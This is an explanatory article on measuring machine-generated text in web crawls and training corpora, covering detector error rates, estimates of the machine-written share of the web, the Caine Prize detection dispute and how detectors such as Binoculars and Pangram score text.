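# Detecting machine-generated text in web corpora as a warning of dataset contamination and web spam

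## Why look for machine-generated text in a whole collection

A corpus is a large collection of documents that people use for study or for training software. The largest ones today consist mostly of web pages. Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to predict the next word across billions of these pages, and the models learn facts and phrasing from them. For most of the web's history, people building a corpus could assume that humans had written nearly all of it. Programs now write a large share of new pages, so a corpus collected from the web also includes machine-generated text.

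Machine-generated text is text that a program wrote, wholly or mostly, but some definitions are broader. The survey *Machine Generated Text* (Crothers, Japkowicz and Viktor, 2022) includes any natural language "produced, modified, or extended by a machine", which covers a human essay put through translation software. Estimates of the share of machine text on the web can therefore vary considerably with the definition alone.

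### From a website to a training set or a search result

Many corpora start from Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes an archive of the web in roughly monthly snapshots, called crawls. Its *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes a crawl that ran from 2 to 18 June and collected 2.10 billion pages from 40.8 million hosts (roughly, site addresses). Of those pages, 479 million were at addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. The archive offers the raw server responses, which take up about 83 tebibytes compressed, and the plain text alone, which takes up less than 6 tebibytes.

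Training-set builders take one or more of these crawls, strip out menus and login boxes, drop very short pages, remove duplicates, choose the languages they want and usually apply a quality filter. The remaining text goes into the training set, often alongside books and computer code. Nobody reads it first, because one person reading a page a minute, day and night, would need nearly 4,000 years to get through the June crawl.

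Search engines also crawl the web. They store the pages in an index, which links words to the pages that contain them, and rank the matching pages when someone types a query. A high rank brings visitors, and visitors bring advertising money, so people have long made pages that are meant to rank well but offer readers little. Such pages are called web spam, and they existed long before language models. Spammers then had to either pay writers or copy pages and fill in templates, which is cheap but produces thousands of near-identical texts that deduplication software easily catches. A language model can produce new wording on every request for almost nothing.

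Two early cases in the survey by Crothers and colleagues illustrate how little effort it takes to flood a site with machine-generated text, even with models far weaker than any current one. One project submitted text from GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, to a federal website for public comments until generated comments made up half of the total. In the other case, a model trained on posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum, posted on that same board and at its peak accounted for roughly a tenth of the board's activity over 24 hours.

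As a result, more pages compete for the same few places in search results, and training sets become contaminated. Dataset contamination here means machine-generated text in a corpus that is meant to record human writing. (The term also often refers to test questions that leak into training data, which is a separate problem.) Contamination matters partly because of model collapse, the decline of models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models, and partly because linguists and historians who use the web to study how people write need text written by people.

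### What a detector gets right and wrong

A detector is a program that scores how likely a text is to be machine-generated. The user picks a threshold, and the detector flags every document that scores above it. Suppose someone runs a detector on 1,000 documents, 100 written by a program and 900 by people.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-generated | 90 | 10 | 100 |
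| Human-written | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

Four numbers describe this result:

- Prevalence is the true share of machine-generated documents in the collection: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
- Sensitivity is the share of machine-generated documents that the detector flags: 90 of 100, or 90%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of human-written documents that it flags by mistake: 18 of 900, or 2%.
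- Precision is the share of flagged documents that really are machine-generated: 90 of 108, or about 83%.

The counts are invented, but the sensitivity is realistic for a hard case. Epoch AI, a research group, had language models imitate particular writers' styles and tested the results with the versions of commercial detectors available in June 2026. Pangram missed 10.1% of the imitations and GPTZero missed 10.8%.

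The false-positive rate is easy to confuse with precision, the share of flags that are correct. In the table, the detector flags only 2% of the human documents, yet 17% of its flags are wrong because there are many more human documents than machine-generated ones. Precision also depends on the collection. If the same detector were run on 1,000 pages from 2019, when language models had written almost nothing on the web, it would flag about 20 of them, all in error. A rate of 20 flags per thousand in a new corpus is therefore not evidence of machine-generated text, since false positives alone would produce it.

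Vendors like to advertise a single figure, accuracy, which is the share of all verdicts that are correct. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) warns in *Pangram is not an oracle* that accuracy depends heavily on how much machine text the test set contains. The accuracy in the table is 97.2%, but a program that answered "human" every time, and so detected nothing, would still score 90%.

### One document or a whole collection

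Detectors can help a teacher or editor find out who wrote a document, or help someone who maintains a corpus find out whether machine-generated text is accumulating in it, and roughly how fast. Research started with the first problem. In *Unsupervised and Distributional Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Gallé, Rozen and colleagues (2021) observed that existing methods assumed that researchers had training samples from the generator they wanted to detect, and that the detector judged each text separately.

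They thought both unrealistic. Anyone who wants to avoid detection can retrain the model or change how it picks words, so that its output no longer matches the samples. Detectors also do much worse on subjects they were not trained for. They also objected that, in most uses, the origin of a single document is not the real problem. A sports report generated from a simple template harms nobody, and a person can write a false news story by hand. They worried instead about a model producing huge amounts of human-like text that leans towards one opinion or topic.

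The researchers therefore tried to find the machine-generated part of a collection without labelled examples, given a suspicion that this part was large. They mixed passages from popular Project Gutenberg books with a roughly equal number of continuations that GPT-2 had written from the same openings. They then ranked the passages by suspicion, starting from phrases that recur across the collection more often than expected in human writing. The ranking worked fairly well. In the version with no labels, using the largest model they tested and the harder of two ways of generating text, about 80 of the first 100 passages were machine-generated.

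The signal in that run came from looking at many documents together. The 25 most suspicious passages mistakenly included one from *Moby-Dick* and one from an English translation of the *Odyssey*. Gallé and colleagues print these next to passages that GPT-2 did write, and remark that nothing apparent in a single example would let a reader judge its origin.

Their paper closes with the hope that more work on the style of generated text could supply "warning signals that machine-generated content is flooding a certain corpus", and could also pick out examples of such text. This aim is modest and easier to reach than proving authorship, but in 2021 it was still only a hope. Their test collection was built to be half machine text, so they knew before the experiment that it contained some, whereas the share in a real corpus may be 1% or 40%.

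### What a useful warning contains, and why it should come early

To act on a warning about machine-generated text, people first need to know how much of a collection it makes up. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl contained text that a language model had generated or edited, with a range of 22.9% to 24.4%. Because this figure includes edited text, the share of pages that a model wrote wholly or mostly is presumably lower.

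It also needs a trend. By the same estimates, the share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Detector errors can distort a trend less than a level. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of human pages in every crawl, the error inflates each month's figure but largely cancels when one month is subtracted from another. This depends on the error rate staying constant. Human writing on the web and the kinds of site in a crawl both change, so Visokay and colleagues let the error rates in their model shift over time.

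The third part is a set of example documents. An engineer can't fix anything with only a percentage, but may find that 50 flagged pages come from three websites, or are product listings that a shop's software has been filling in since 2015. Gallé and colleagues intended their method to give human reviewers a batch of suspicious documents, so they judged it by its precision among the top-ranked documents more than by its accuracy over the whole collection.

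It helps to detect machine-generated text early, because filtering leaves more of it behind as its share of the collection grows. If the builder deletes everything flagged by the detector in the table, 892 documents remain, of which 10 (about 1%) are machine-generated, and 18 human documents are lost. If the builder waits until half the collection is machine-generated, the same detector, with the same error rates, flags 450 of those 500 documents and misses 50, so the cleaned corpus is about 9% machine-generated. If the builder also keeps adding pages without recording when each was added, the date can no longer be used as a clue.

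Old crawls are the other reason to start early. Almost no page from before 2022 came from a language model, so nearly every flag on such a page is a mistake, and the share of these pages that a detector flags gives its false-positive rate on real web text, including spam and broken grammar. Visokay and colleagues use crawls back to January 2019 for this purpose. Common Crawl still has those crawls, but a company with its own crawler may have overwritten its old copies, and the web of 2019 can't be crawled again. It helps to keep the raw pages as well as the extracted text, so that the same software can process old and new material before anyone compares them.

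### The Caine Prize dispute

In October 2026 the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing with "The Blue Fighter". Within days *The Atlantic* published an article by the journalist Vauhini Vara suggesting that the story was AI-written. Vara had run the story, every earlier winner and other writing by Kundizeza through the detector Pangram (Literary Hub, *Is It or Isn't It?*, 2026). Pangram flagged all of "The Blue Fighter" except an excerpt from another author's poem (Mutsaka, *Zimbabwe's Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI to write his story*, 2026). Kundizeza denied using AI. Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the prize's trustees, complained that the magazine had not waited for "real human investigation" (BBC, *Zimbabwean author denies using AI to write award-winning story*, 2026).

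The Caine Prize then carried out a review, and its findings, dated 11 November, are on the prize's *Press* page. Reviewers interviewed the author, the judges and the magazine that first ran the story. An independent forensic investigator examined the metadata of the drafts, four Word documents representing up to 27 hours of writing and editing between April and June 2025. The review found no evidence of generative AI, and the award stands. The trustees added that detection tools alone "are not a reliable basis for determining authorship".

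*The Atlantic* made a serious argument in NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026), which was that one of the most accurate detectors rated "The Blue Fighter" almost 100% AI and all 25 previous winners 100% human. Like the old crawls, the earlier winners are a check on false positives, but 25 is a small number. A detector that wrongly flagged one human story in twenty would still rate all 25 as human more than a quarter of the time. Pangram's own tests are far larger, and the company reports no false positives on 25,996 student essays. Bender distrusts a perfect score because it often means that something is wrong with the test, such as test texts that were also in the training data, though a very good detector would also produce one. Either way, a result on student essays may not hold for literary fiction like "The Blue Fighter".

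If a detector wrongly flagged one human-written text in 10,000, the error would change the estimated share of machine-generated text in Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl of 2.14 billion pages by at most a hundredth of a percentage point. An analyst could also measure the error rate and correct the estimate for it. But if juries, editors and readers used the same detector to check 100,000 stories that people wrote themselves, it would wrongly flag about ten authors. Their scores would look just like those of people who had submitted machine-generated text, so someone would have to look at the drafts to tell them apart.

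The choice of whose work to check also matters. All the writers accused in this year's prize disputes were nonwhite, NPR reports, and Wakatama calls that racism. A 2023 study by a Stanford researcher found that many detectors misclassified the English of non-native writers. Most studies of Pangram, a later detector, have found no such errors. Even a detector with equal error rates for everyone would do unequal harm if people used it mainly to check Black writers' work.

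The software can still be useful. In *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, Requarth credits Pangram with "genuinely useful work at the population level" in studies of newspapers and peer review. Requarth objects to people who say they care only about aggregate trends and then publish a table labeling named writers "AI-generated".

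## How machine-generated text has built up on the web

Software was writing web pages long before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Online shops and weather sites have long used templates, in which a program inserts names, prices or temperatures into sentences that a person wrote once. Spammers could use templates to make a separate page for every town where somebody might look for a plumber. Unlike templates, machine translation could produce running prose on any subject. It has been free online since late 1997, so it had been adding text to the web for 25 years when ChatGPT came out.

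### Machine translation before 2022

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) found machine-generated text almost by accident in an early audit of a training corpus, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. They examined C4, a set of 365 million English documents that Google researchers had filtered from Common Crawl's April 2019 crawl and used to train language models. The filters were meant to remove anything that wasn't natural English. They discarded lines without closing punctuation, documents of fewer than five sentences and pages with placeholder text.

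Even so, the website that supplied the most words to C4 was patents.google.com, where Google publishes machine translations of foreign patents into English. Some of the older patents had first gone through text-recognition software, which makes spelling mistakes and skips words. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require applicants to file in a language other than English. That is an upper bound on the machine-translated share, because many of these offices also let applicants supply their own translations.

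By the counts that Dodge and colleagues give for each patent office, this comes to about 9,600 patents, or one document in 38,000. Patents are long, so a site with so few pages could still rank first by word count. The audit looked for machine-generated text only on this site, where Google says that it translates patents. The amount in the rest of C4 remained unknown, though the researchers expected the proportion to grow.

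Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, searched much more widely. They started from sentence pairs that earlier researchers had matched across languages in 32 crawls from December 2017 to February 2020. They joined the pairs into sets, so that an English "hello" with a Spanish match and a Portuguese match became one set in three languages. The sets contained 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages, and 57.1% of the sentences belonged to sets of three or more languages.

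Nobody had labelled these sentences as human or machine translations, so the evidence is indirect. An automatic scorer rated translation quality at 74.5 on average for sentences that existed in only two languages and 68.3 for those in eight or more. Few publishers would pay human translators for eight poor versions of a sentence. Linguists also sorted 10,000 English sentences by topic, and "conversation and opinion" made up 22.5% of those in two languages but 40.1% of those in eight or more. The researchers looked up 100 of the latter on the web and found that most came from articles that took little effort or expertise to write, such as six tips for new boat owners. They concluded that people were writing such articles in English and using software to translate them into many languages, probably to earn advertising money from each version.

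The 57.1% is a share of the sentences that had a translation, not of the whole web. In those crawls, 9.4% of all English sentences and 17.5% of all French sentences had a match in another language. Even these figures include human originals, since Thompson and colleagues did not try to work out which sentence in a set came first. For languages with little text online, where the problem was worst, they infer that software generated a large part of all the text on the web.

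Recent studies cover only text from language models, so a patent that Google's software translated in 2016 counts as human writing in all the figures below. People who say the web held almost no machine text before ChatGPT are not counting such translations.

### Three counts since ChatGPT

Three research groups have published widely quoted figures for machine-generated text on the English-language web. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) uses 10,000 random English pages of any age from each of 49 crawls. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) samples only new websites from the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that saves copies of web pages. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026) covers only articles with a publication date.

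| | Bestvater and colleagues | Dolezal and colleagues | Graphite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Crawls from January 2021 to July 2026 | August 2022 to May 2025 | Articles dated January 2020 to March 2026 |
| What they counted | Pages of any age | Newly archived pages, one per host | Articles and list articles |
| Sample | 490,000 pages | Target of 10,000 addresses a month | 55,400 articles |
| Text they tested | Text of the page | Longest paragraph, if at least 100 words | Articles of at least 100 words |
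| Detector | Open Pangram | Pangram v3 | Average of Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero |
| What counts as machine text | Any significant sign of AI writing or editing | AI-generated or AI-assisted | Mostly AI-generated |
| Result | 10% of pages in July 2026 | About 35% by mid-2025 | About 50% since early 2025 |

The Pew figures are raw counts of flagged pages. Open Pangram, a free detector from the company Pangram, scores each text from 0 to 1, and Bestvater and colleagues counted any page that scored 0.2 or more. It flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, which Pew Research Center attributes to false positives. To check that the result did not depend on one detector, the researchers also ran 62,370 pages through Pangram's commercial detector. The two detectors agreed on 96% of pages and showed the same upward trend. Because most pages are human-written, they would often agree even by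 chance. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Machine-generated text is spread unevenly across top-level domains. In the 2026 crawls, the detector flagged 9.4% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages and about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. Only roughly five of the 669 .gov pages were flagged, too few to conclude much about government websites.

Dolezal and colleagues counted a page as new in the month when the Internet Archive first saved it. They used that first copy to avoid counting text added later, but an old page first saved in 2024 would still count as new. They also took only one address from each host, which keeps a giant site from dominating the sample and makes the result closer to a share of websites than a share of pages.

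Graphite is a marketing agency that helps companies get traffic from search engines and chatbots, so it has a commercial interest in what people believe about machine-written articles. It has released its classifications but withheld the articles' web addresses to avoid identifying particular companies, which means outsiders can recompute the averages but can't read the articles.

Graphite's method is otherwise careful. Its three detectors flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT as machine-generated, and missed on average less than 2% of test articles written by three recent models. Mostly machine-generated articles made up 35.9% of new articles a year after ChatGPT's release and 48% after two years. The share then levelled off, at 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025, 50.9% in the last quarter and 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026. Graphite suspects that publishers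 held back from publishing more because such articles did badly in search results.

Bestvater and colleagues also report that the detector flagged 35% of pages in the July 2026 crawl with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. Pew Research Center describes this as broadly in line with the 35% that Dolezal and colleagues found, but the match is partly luck. The Pew figure pools pages from nearly four years, including early 2023, when few people had started using chatbots to write, while Dolezal and colleagues' figure covers only the last months of a study that ended in May 2025.

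The Pew figure fits better with Graphite's, although 35% and 50% look further apart. If publishers put out the same number of articles every month and the machine share rose in a straight line between the points Graphite reports, about 38% of all articles published since ChatGPT's release would be mostly machine-generated. Graphite's figure differs more from that of Dolezal and colleagues, by about 15 points for the first half of 2025. Articles may contain more machine text than other new pages, and old pages that the Internet Archive discovered late would pull its figure down.

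### How 10% and 35% can both be right

The 10% in the Pew data is a share of the stock, meaning every page in the crawl, old or new. The 35% is a share of the flow, the pages that people have added since ChatGPT. If no older page contains text from a language model, then:

share of all pages = (fraction of pages that are new) × (share of new pages)

For this to give 10%, the fraction of new pages has to be 0.10 / 0.35, or about 29%. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of old pages, the fraction falls only to 26%.

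So the two figures are compatible if a little over a quarter of the pages in the July 2026 crawl date from after November 2022, but that is hard to establish. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that 0.7 billion of 2.14 billion pages, or 33%, had addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. The share was 23% in the June crawl. *July 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Vaughan, 2025) reports 32% for a year earlier. But an address that is new to the archive can belong to a ten-year-old page that the crawler had never reached, so these numbers put no firm limit on how many pages are recent.

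In their audit of C4, Dodge and colleagues looked up when the Internet Archive had first saved a million of the corpus's addresses, and estimated that 92% of the pages dated from 2011 to 2019. If pages disappear from the web at a steady rate, this would make about two-thirds of a crawl less than three and a half years old, far more than 29%. The estimate is rough because the Archive often saves a page many months after it goes up, which makes pages look younger than they are. The Archive had also saved only about 65% of the addresses, and C4 had been filtered. If two-thirds of the July 2026 pages were new, at most 15% of new pages could be machine text, because otherwise the total would exceed 10%.

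In that case the 35% would be far too high for new pages in general. This is plausible because only 10% to 15% of the sampled pages have a publication date in their code, and Pew Research Center warns that these are not a random subset of the web. Publishing software usually adds dates to news stories and blog posts, but a shop listing or a dentist's home page often has none. If people use chatbots more for blog posts than for other pages, the dated pages will overstate chatbot use on new pages. There are also few dated pages. A crawl sample of 10,000 pages contains at most about 1,500, and some of those are from before ChatGPT.

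The 10% figure is the more reliable measure of how many pages were flagged, because it comes from a random sample of all English pages. The 35% figure applies to dated pages, and the 29% figure follows only if undated pages resemble dated ones.

### Does a flat share of new articles fit a rising total?

The same arithmetic can run forward in time. Call the machine share of the stock S, the machine share of new pages F, and the fraction of pages replaced each year k. Over one year, a fraction k of the old stock drops out and new pages take its place:

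S next year = (1 − k) × S + k × F

Over a year, the machine-generated share of the stock changes by k × (F − S), where k is the fraction of pages that turn over, F is the machine-generated share of new pages, and S is the share in the stock at the start of the year. The stock therefore closes the same fraction of the gap between S and F every year. Suppose a fifth of pages turn over annually, half of new pages are machine text, and the stock starts at 5%. The share reaches 14% after one year, 21% after two and 27% after three. The yearly gains shrink from 9 points to 7 to 6 because the gap gets smaller. If turnover is continuous at rate k and F stays constant, the share after t years is S(t) = F − (F − S₀)e^(−kt), where S₀ is the starting share.

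The model assumes that the collection stays the same size, that human and machine pages disappear at the same rate, and that nobody rewrites old pages. Under those assumptions, once the machine-generated share of new pages stops rising, the share in the whole collection must grow more slowly. Graphite's estimate of the machine-generated share of new articles has been flat since early 2025, so the prediction can be compared with what happened to the whole collection. The largest group in the Pew data is .com pages.

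| Crawls | .com pages flagged | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | 3.76% | 1.00 |
| Second half of 2024 | 4.70% | 0.94 |
| First half of 2025 | 5.48% | 0.78 |
| Second half of 2025 | 6.64% | 1.16 |
| January to July 2026 | 9.35% | 2.71 |

In the first half of 2025, the stock was 44.5 points below a flow of 50%. By the second half it had gained 1.16 points, or 2.6% of that gap. If turnover had stayed the same, it would have gained about another 1.1 points by 2026, but it gained 2.7. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because each half-yearly sample contains at least 34,000 .com pages. The corrected estimates from Visokay and colleagues also rise faster after January 2025.

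The stock of machine-generated text grew faster after its share of new articles levelled off, so at least one assumption must be wrong. Some acceleration between 2023 and 2025 would have been expected, because that share was still rising then.

The most important reason is probably that Graphite measures only articles, while the Pew sample contains every sort of page. Graphite's data excludes pages such as hotel descriptions and roofers' lists of services. Content marketers were early users of language models, and small businesses may now be catching up. Visokay and colleagues attribute about four-fifths of the growth since December 2021 to sites with few links from well-connected sites, which are largely those of small businesses, local organisations and individuals. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove that such sites started using language models later.

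People also use chatbots to rewrite old pages. If a hotel owner pastes in a description from 2014 and publishes the improved version at the same address, that adds a page of machine-edited text to the stock without adding to the flow of new pages. The Pew study's low threshold would catch many such pages. Graphite's series would count a rewritten article only if a program had written most of it, and would assign it to an earlier year if it kept its original date.

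Turnover may also have sped up, if publishers are adding far more pages with the same mix of human and machine text. But to match the .com figures, the share of pages replaced each half-year would have to rise from 2.6% to more than 6%, a large increase in so short a time.

Part of the rise may come from how Common Crawl collects pages. Common Crawl treats each monthly crawl as a sample of the web, and the size of the sample depends on which addresses are available to start from and how often the crawler revisits known pages. Between July 2025 and August 2026, the number of hosts in a crawl fell from 47.6 million to 40.2 million. If most of the hosts that dropped out were old and rarely updated, the machine-generated share of the crawl would rise even if the web had not changed. The crawler can also reach pages long after they are published, so some machine-generated articles from 2023 and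 2024 may only now be appearing in the crawls.

A less convincing explanation is that detectors fail to recognise text from the newest models, which could make the machine-generated share of new articles look flat while the true share kept rising. Graphite's tests used articles that models had written from a short summary with one set of instructions, and people who want to avoid detection will do more than that. But Open Pangram comes from the same company as one of Graphite's detectors, and text that both missed would also lower the count of all pages.

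Researchers can't tell from the published figures how much each of these contributes. They could learn more by looking up when each address in several crawls was first archived, then computing the machine-generated share of pages for each of those years. If the share rises from one crawl to the next among pages first archived in 2015, people are rewriting old pages. If it is still rising among new pages that aren't articles, Graphite's plateau is confined to articles.

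### Choices to make before taking a sample

Anyone measuring their own collection has to decide whether to count by page, site or word. A random sample of pages gives a site with a million generated pages 200,000 times the weight of a personal blog with five posts, while a sample of one page per site weights them equally. The choice affects the result because Visokay and colleagues find machine text on 27.5% of pages in the least-linked group of sites and 11.6% in the most-linked group. The least-linked group makes up 90% of sites but only about two-fifths of the pages they could test, so counting by site gives it much more weight. Someone building a training set can also weight each page by its number of words, since the model will train on words. This would give more weight to the patents in C4, which would barely affect a count of pages.

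The choice between sampling all pages and sampling only new ones also matters. Someone about to train a model on a whole crawl needs to know the machine-generated share of all pages, but new pages are better for early warning because a change appears there sooner and is larger. Identifying new pages requires dates, and no available source of dates is fully reliable. Few pages state when they were published, publishers can alter the date, and an archive may first save a page years after it was published. A team that runs its own crawler can at least record the day it first found each address.

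Studies also differ in which text from the page they give the detector. Bestvater and colleagues used the plain-text files that Common Crawl supplies, which can include menus and cookie notices along with the main text. Visokay and colleagues used software that tries to keep only the main text, and Dolezal and colleagues kept a single paragraph. If a page has a generated product description and a menu written by a person, including the menu can lower the page's score. Using a single paragraph avoids this problem, but the rest of the page may have a different origin. For a training corpus, it makes sense to extract text the same way the corpus does.

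Detectors do poorly on very short texts, so most studies set a minimum length. Visokay and colleagues require 500 characters of main text, about 80 English words, and only 58% of the pages in their crawls qualify. They estimate that 32.8% of English-only pages in August 2026 contain machine-generated or machine-edited text. That is more than three times Pew's figure of 10% for July, although both studies sampled Common Crawl and used Open Pangram. The minimum length can account for only part of the gap. If 42% of the Pew sample was too short and the detector had flagged none of those pages, leaving them out would raise Pew's figure to about 17%. Differences in text extraction and thresholds, along with the correction for pages that detectors miss, must account for most of the rest.

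Language makes nearly as large a difference. All three studies in the earlier table cover only English, while Visokay and colleagues put the share at 17.0% on pages with no English, about half the English figure. A multilingual corpus needs a separate estimate for each main language the detector can handle. In languages with little text online, old machine translation may be a bigger problem than chatbots, and the corpus builder must decide whether to count it.

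Finally, Common Crawl can't collect pages behind a login, and sites that block its crawler or charge for access are missing or under-represented. These include many newspapers and most of the big social networks. If those newspapers publish mainly human writing, an estimate from the crawl overstates the machine-generated share of what people read online. For social media, the error could go in either direction. These gaps don't bias an estimate for a training corpus built from the same crawl, because the corpus lacks the same pages. But an estimate for the whole web would require sampling the missing sites separately.

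## How detectors score a single page

Every count in the previous section began with a detector, a program that turns the text of one page into a number. Detectors do this in two main ways. Some use a frozen language model, one not trained further for the task, to measure how predictable the words are. Others are classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing.

### Ranking each word

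A language model processes a text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Programs that generate text mostly pick tokens with high probabilities, because unlikely picks soon make a text incoherent. People use unlikely words more often than these programs do.

*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) turned this difference into a tool for readers. It looks up how highly GPT-2 ranked each word of a text, given the words before it, and colours the word green if it was in the top 10 predictions, yellow if in the top 100, red if in the top 1,000 and purple if lower. A passage about unicorns in the Andes, generated by a larger GPT-2 model, had no purple words and very few red ones. A *New York Times* article and a scientific abstract had far more of both. Across all the samples, words outside the top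 100 were 2.41 times as common in human text as in generated text.

With GLTR, the reader decides whether a text is machine-generated. When 35 students judged short texts, they were right 54.2% of the time without GLTR's colours and 72.3% with them. The generated texts came from GPT-2 and from a *Washington Post* program that wrote up local sports results, so these percentages don't apply to current models.

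Later detectors replace the colours with an average. For a text of L tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/L) × sum of log(probability of each token, given the tokens before it)

A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, so predictable text has a low average.

This average also depends on the subject. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The result had a log-perplexity of 2.20, above the mean for both human and machine text. The words "capybara" and "astrophysicist" are predictable given the request, but a detector scores the text without it.

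### Dividing by the expected surprise

Binoculars, the detector that Hans and colleagues built, corrects for odd subjects by using two related models. By default these are Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct, a version of the same model with extra training in following instructions. The score is a ratio:

Binoculars score = log-perplexity of the text ÷ log cross-perplexity

The numerator measures how improbable the text's words are under Falcon-7B-Instruct. The denominator measures how improbable Falcon-7B's predictions for the same positions are, on average, under Falcon-7B-Instruct. An unusual subject raises both numbers.

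Here is an invented example with a single position. After "The cat sat on the", Falcon-7B gives "mat" a probability of 0.6, "floor" 0.3 and "roof" 0.1, while Falcon-7B-Instruct gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The denominator is −(0.6 log 0.5 + 0.3 log 0.4 + 0.1 log 0.1), or 0.92. If the text continues with "mat", the numerator is 0.69 and the ratio is 0.75. If it continues with "roof", the numerator is 2.30 and the ratio is 2.5. For a real text, Binoculars averages the numerator and the denominator over all positions before dividing.

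| Text | Log-perplexity | Log cross-perplexity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on the capybara | 2.20 | about 3.0 | 0.73 |
| US Constitution | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| "I have a dream" speech | 1.00 | 1.23 | 0.81 |
| First chapter of *A Tale of Two Cities* | 2.72 | 2.75 | 0.99 |
| An unreleased Bob Dylan song | 3.30 | 3.27 | 1.01 |

Hans and colleagues flag texts that score below 0.901, so Binoculars catches the capybara paragraph despite its high perplexity. It also flags the Constitution and the speech, because language models have practically memorised both. Hans and colleagues point out that flagging such texts may be acceptable when searching for plagiarism but harmful when removing machine text from a training corpus. Binoculars could make the same error with scripture, standard licences and much-quoted speeches on web pages.

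At a threshold that wrongly flagged only 0.01% of human texts, Binoculars detected more than 90% of ChatGPT's news stories, creative writing and student essays without being trained on ChatGPT's output. Its success varies with the generator. It detected about 90% of the GPT-4 texts in an existing collection, but only 54 of 129 that Hans and colleagues generated in March 2024. In the same test, it detected 125 of 129 texts by Google's Gemini.

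### Training a classifier on edited text

A trained classifier learns from examples how machine text differs from human text, without needing a theory of the differences. Open Pangram, the free detector behind the Pew figures, comes from *EditLens* by Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Pangram. Earlier detectors mostly classified text as human or machine, so the researchers wanted a score for how much a machine had edited a text.

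The detector's training data started with human-written reviews, stories, news and educational web pages from before 2022. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a counterpart to each text from scratch. The models also edited the human texts, using a list of 303 instructions such as "Fix any mistakes" and "Make it more descriptive". This gave 60,000 training examples.

The researchers then scored each edited text by converting it and the original into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measuring the distance between them. They counted a distance below 0.03 as no machine editing. To check the distances, they had three people used to reading machine text compare 100 pairs of edited versions and pick the more heavily edited one in each pair. The picks agreed moderately with the distances, at 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

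During training, the classifier gets only the edited text and has to predict the distance, so it can later score a page without the original. The best version assigns a probability to each of four levels of editing, then averages the levels, weighted by those probabilities. If the levels were 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 50% and 20%, the score would be 0.6.

On their own test set, this version correctly sorted 90.2% of texts into human, edited and generated. GPTZero managed 74.7% and the commercial Pangram of the time 73.0%. Nearly all of the advantage over Pangram was in edited text, since Pangram gave almost every text a score close to 0 or 1. The new classifier also responded to editing in a sensible way:

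- A machine edit of a human text raised its score by 0.38 on average, while a machine edit of a machine text lowered it by 0.05.
- When human experts edited machine text, the score fell in 88.9% of cases.
- Among nine editing commands in the writing assistant Grammarly, "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest scores, while "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" produced the highest.

The detector did somewhat worse on unfamiliar material. Its combined score for the three classes, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.904 to 0.866 on company emails and to 0.850 on text from a Llama model that was not in its training data. Models released after the detector was trained are also missing from that data.

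These results come from a version with 24 billion parameters. Open Pangram has about 3 billion, so it probably performs worse. For a Llama version of the classifier, *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) counts scores below 0.16 as human, from 0.16 to 0.63 as edited and above 0.63 as generated. If these cut-offs suit Open Pangram, the Pew threshold of 0.2 includes nearly all of the edited range. In the same study, "notably" appeared 27 times as often in machine-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" 21 times as often. A classifier can learn such patterns without anyone listing them.

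### The commercial Pangram

Pangram's commercial detector is a closed product, and its version matters when comparing studies. According to *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026), it scores texts of more than 400 words with a sliding window, one stretch at a time, and then combines the results. Version 3.3, from May 2026, labels each window separately. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) gives that version a false-positive rate of 0.04% and a miss rate of 0.14%. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), version 4.1 flagged no human documents and caught 96.7% of fully machine-generated ones.

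In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero both classified 200 human texts and 200 machine texts without an error, but with only 200 human texts, the actual false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.5%. Miss rates also depend on the kind of machine text. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram missed about a tenth of the imitations of particular writers, far more than the 0.14% above.

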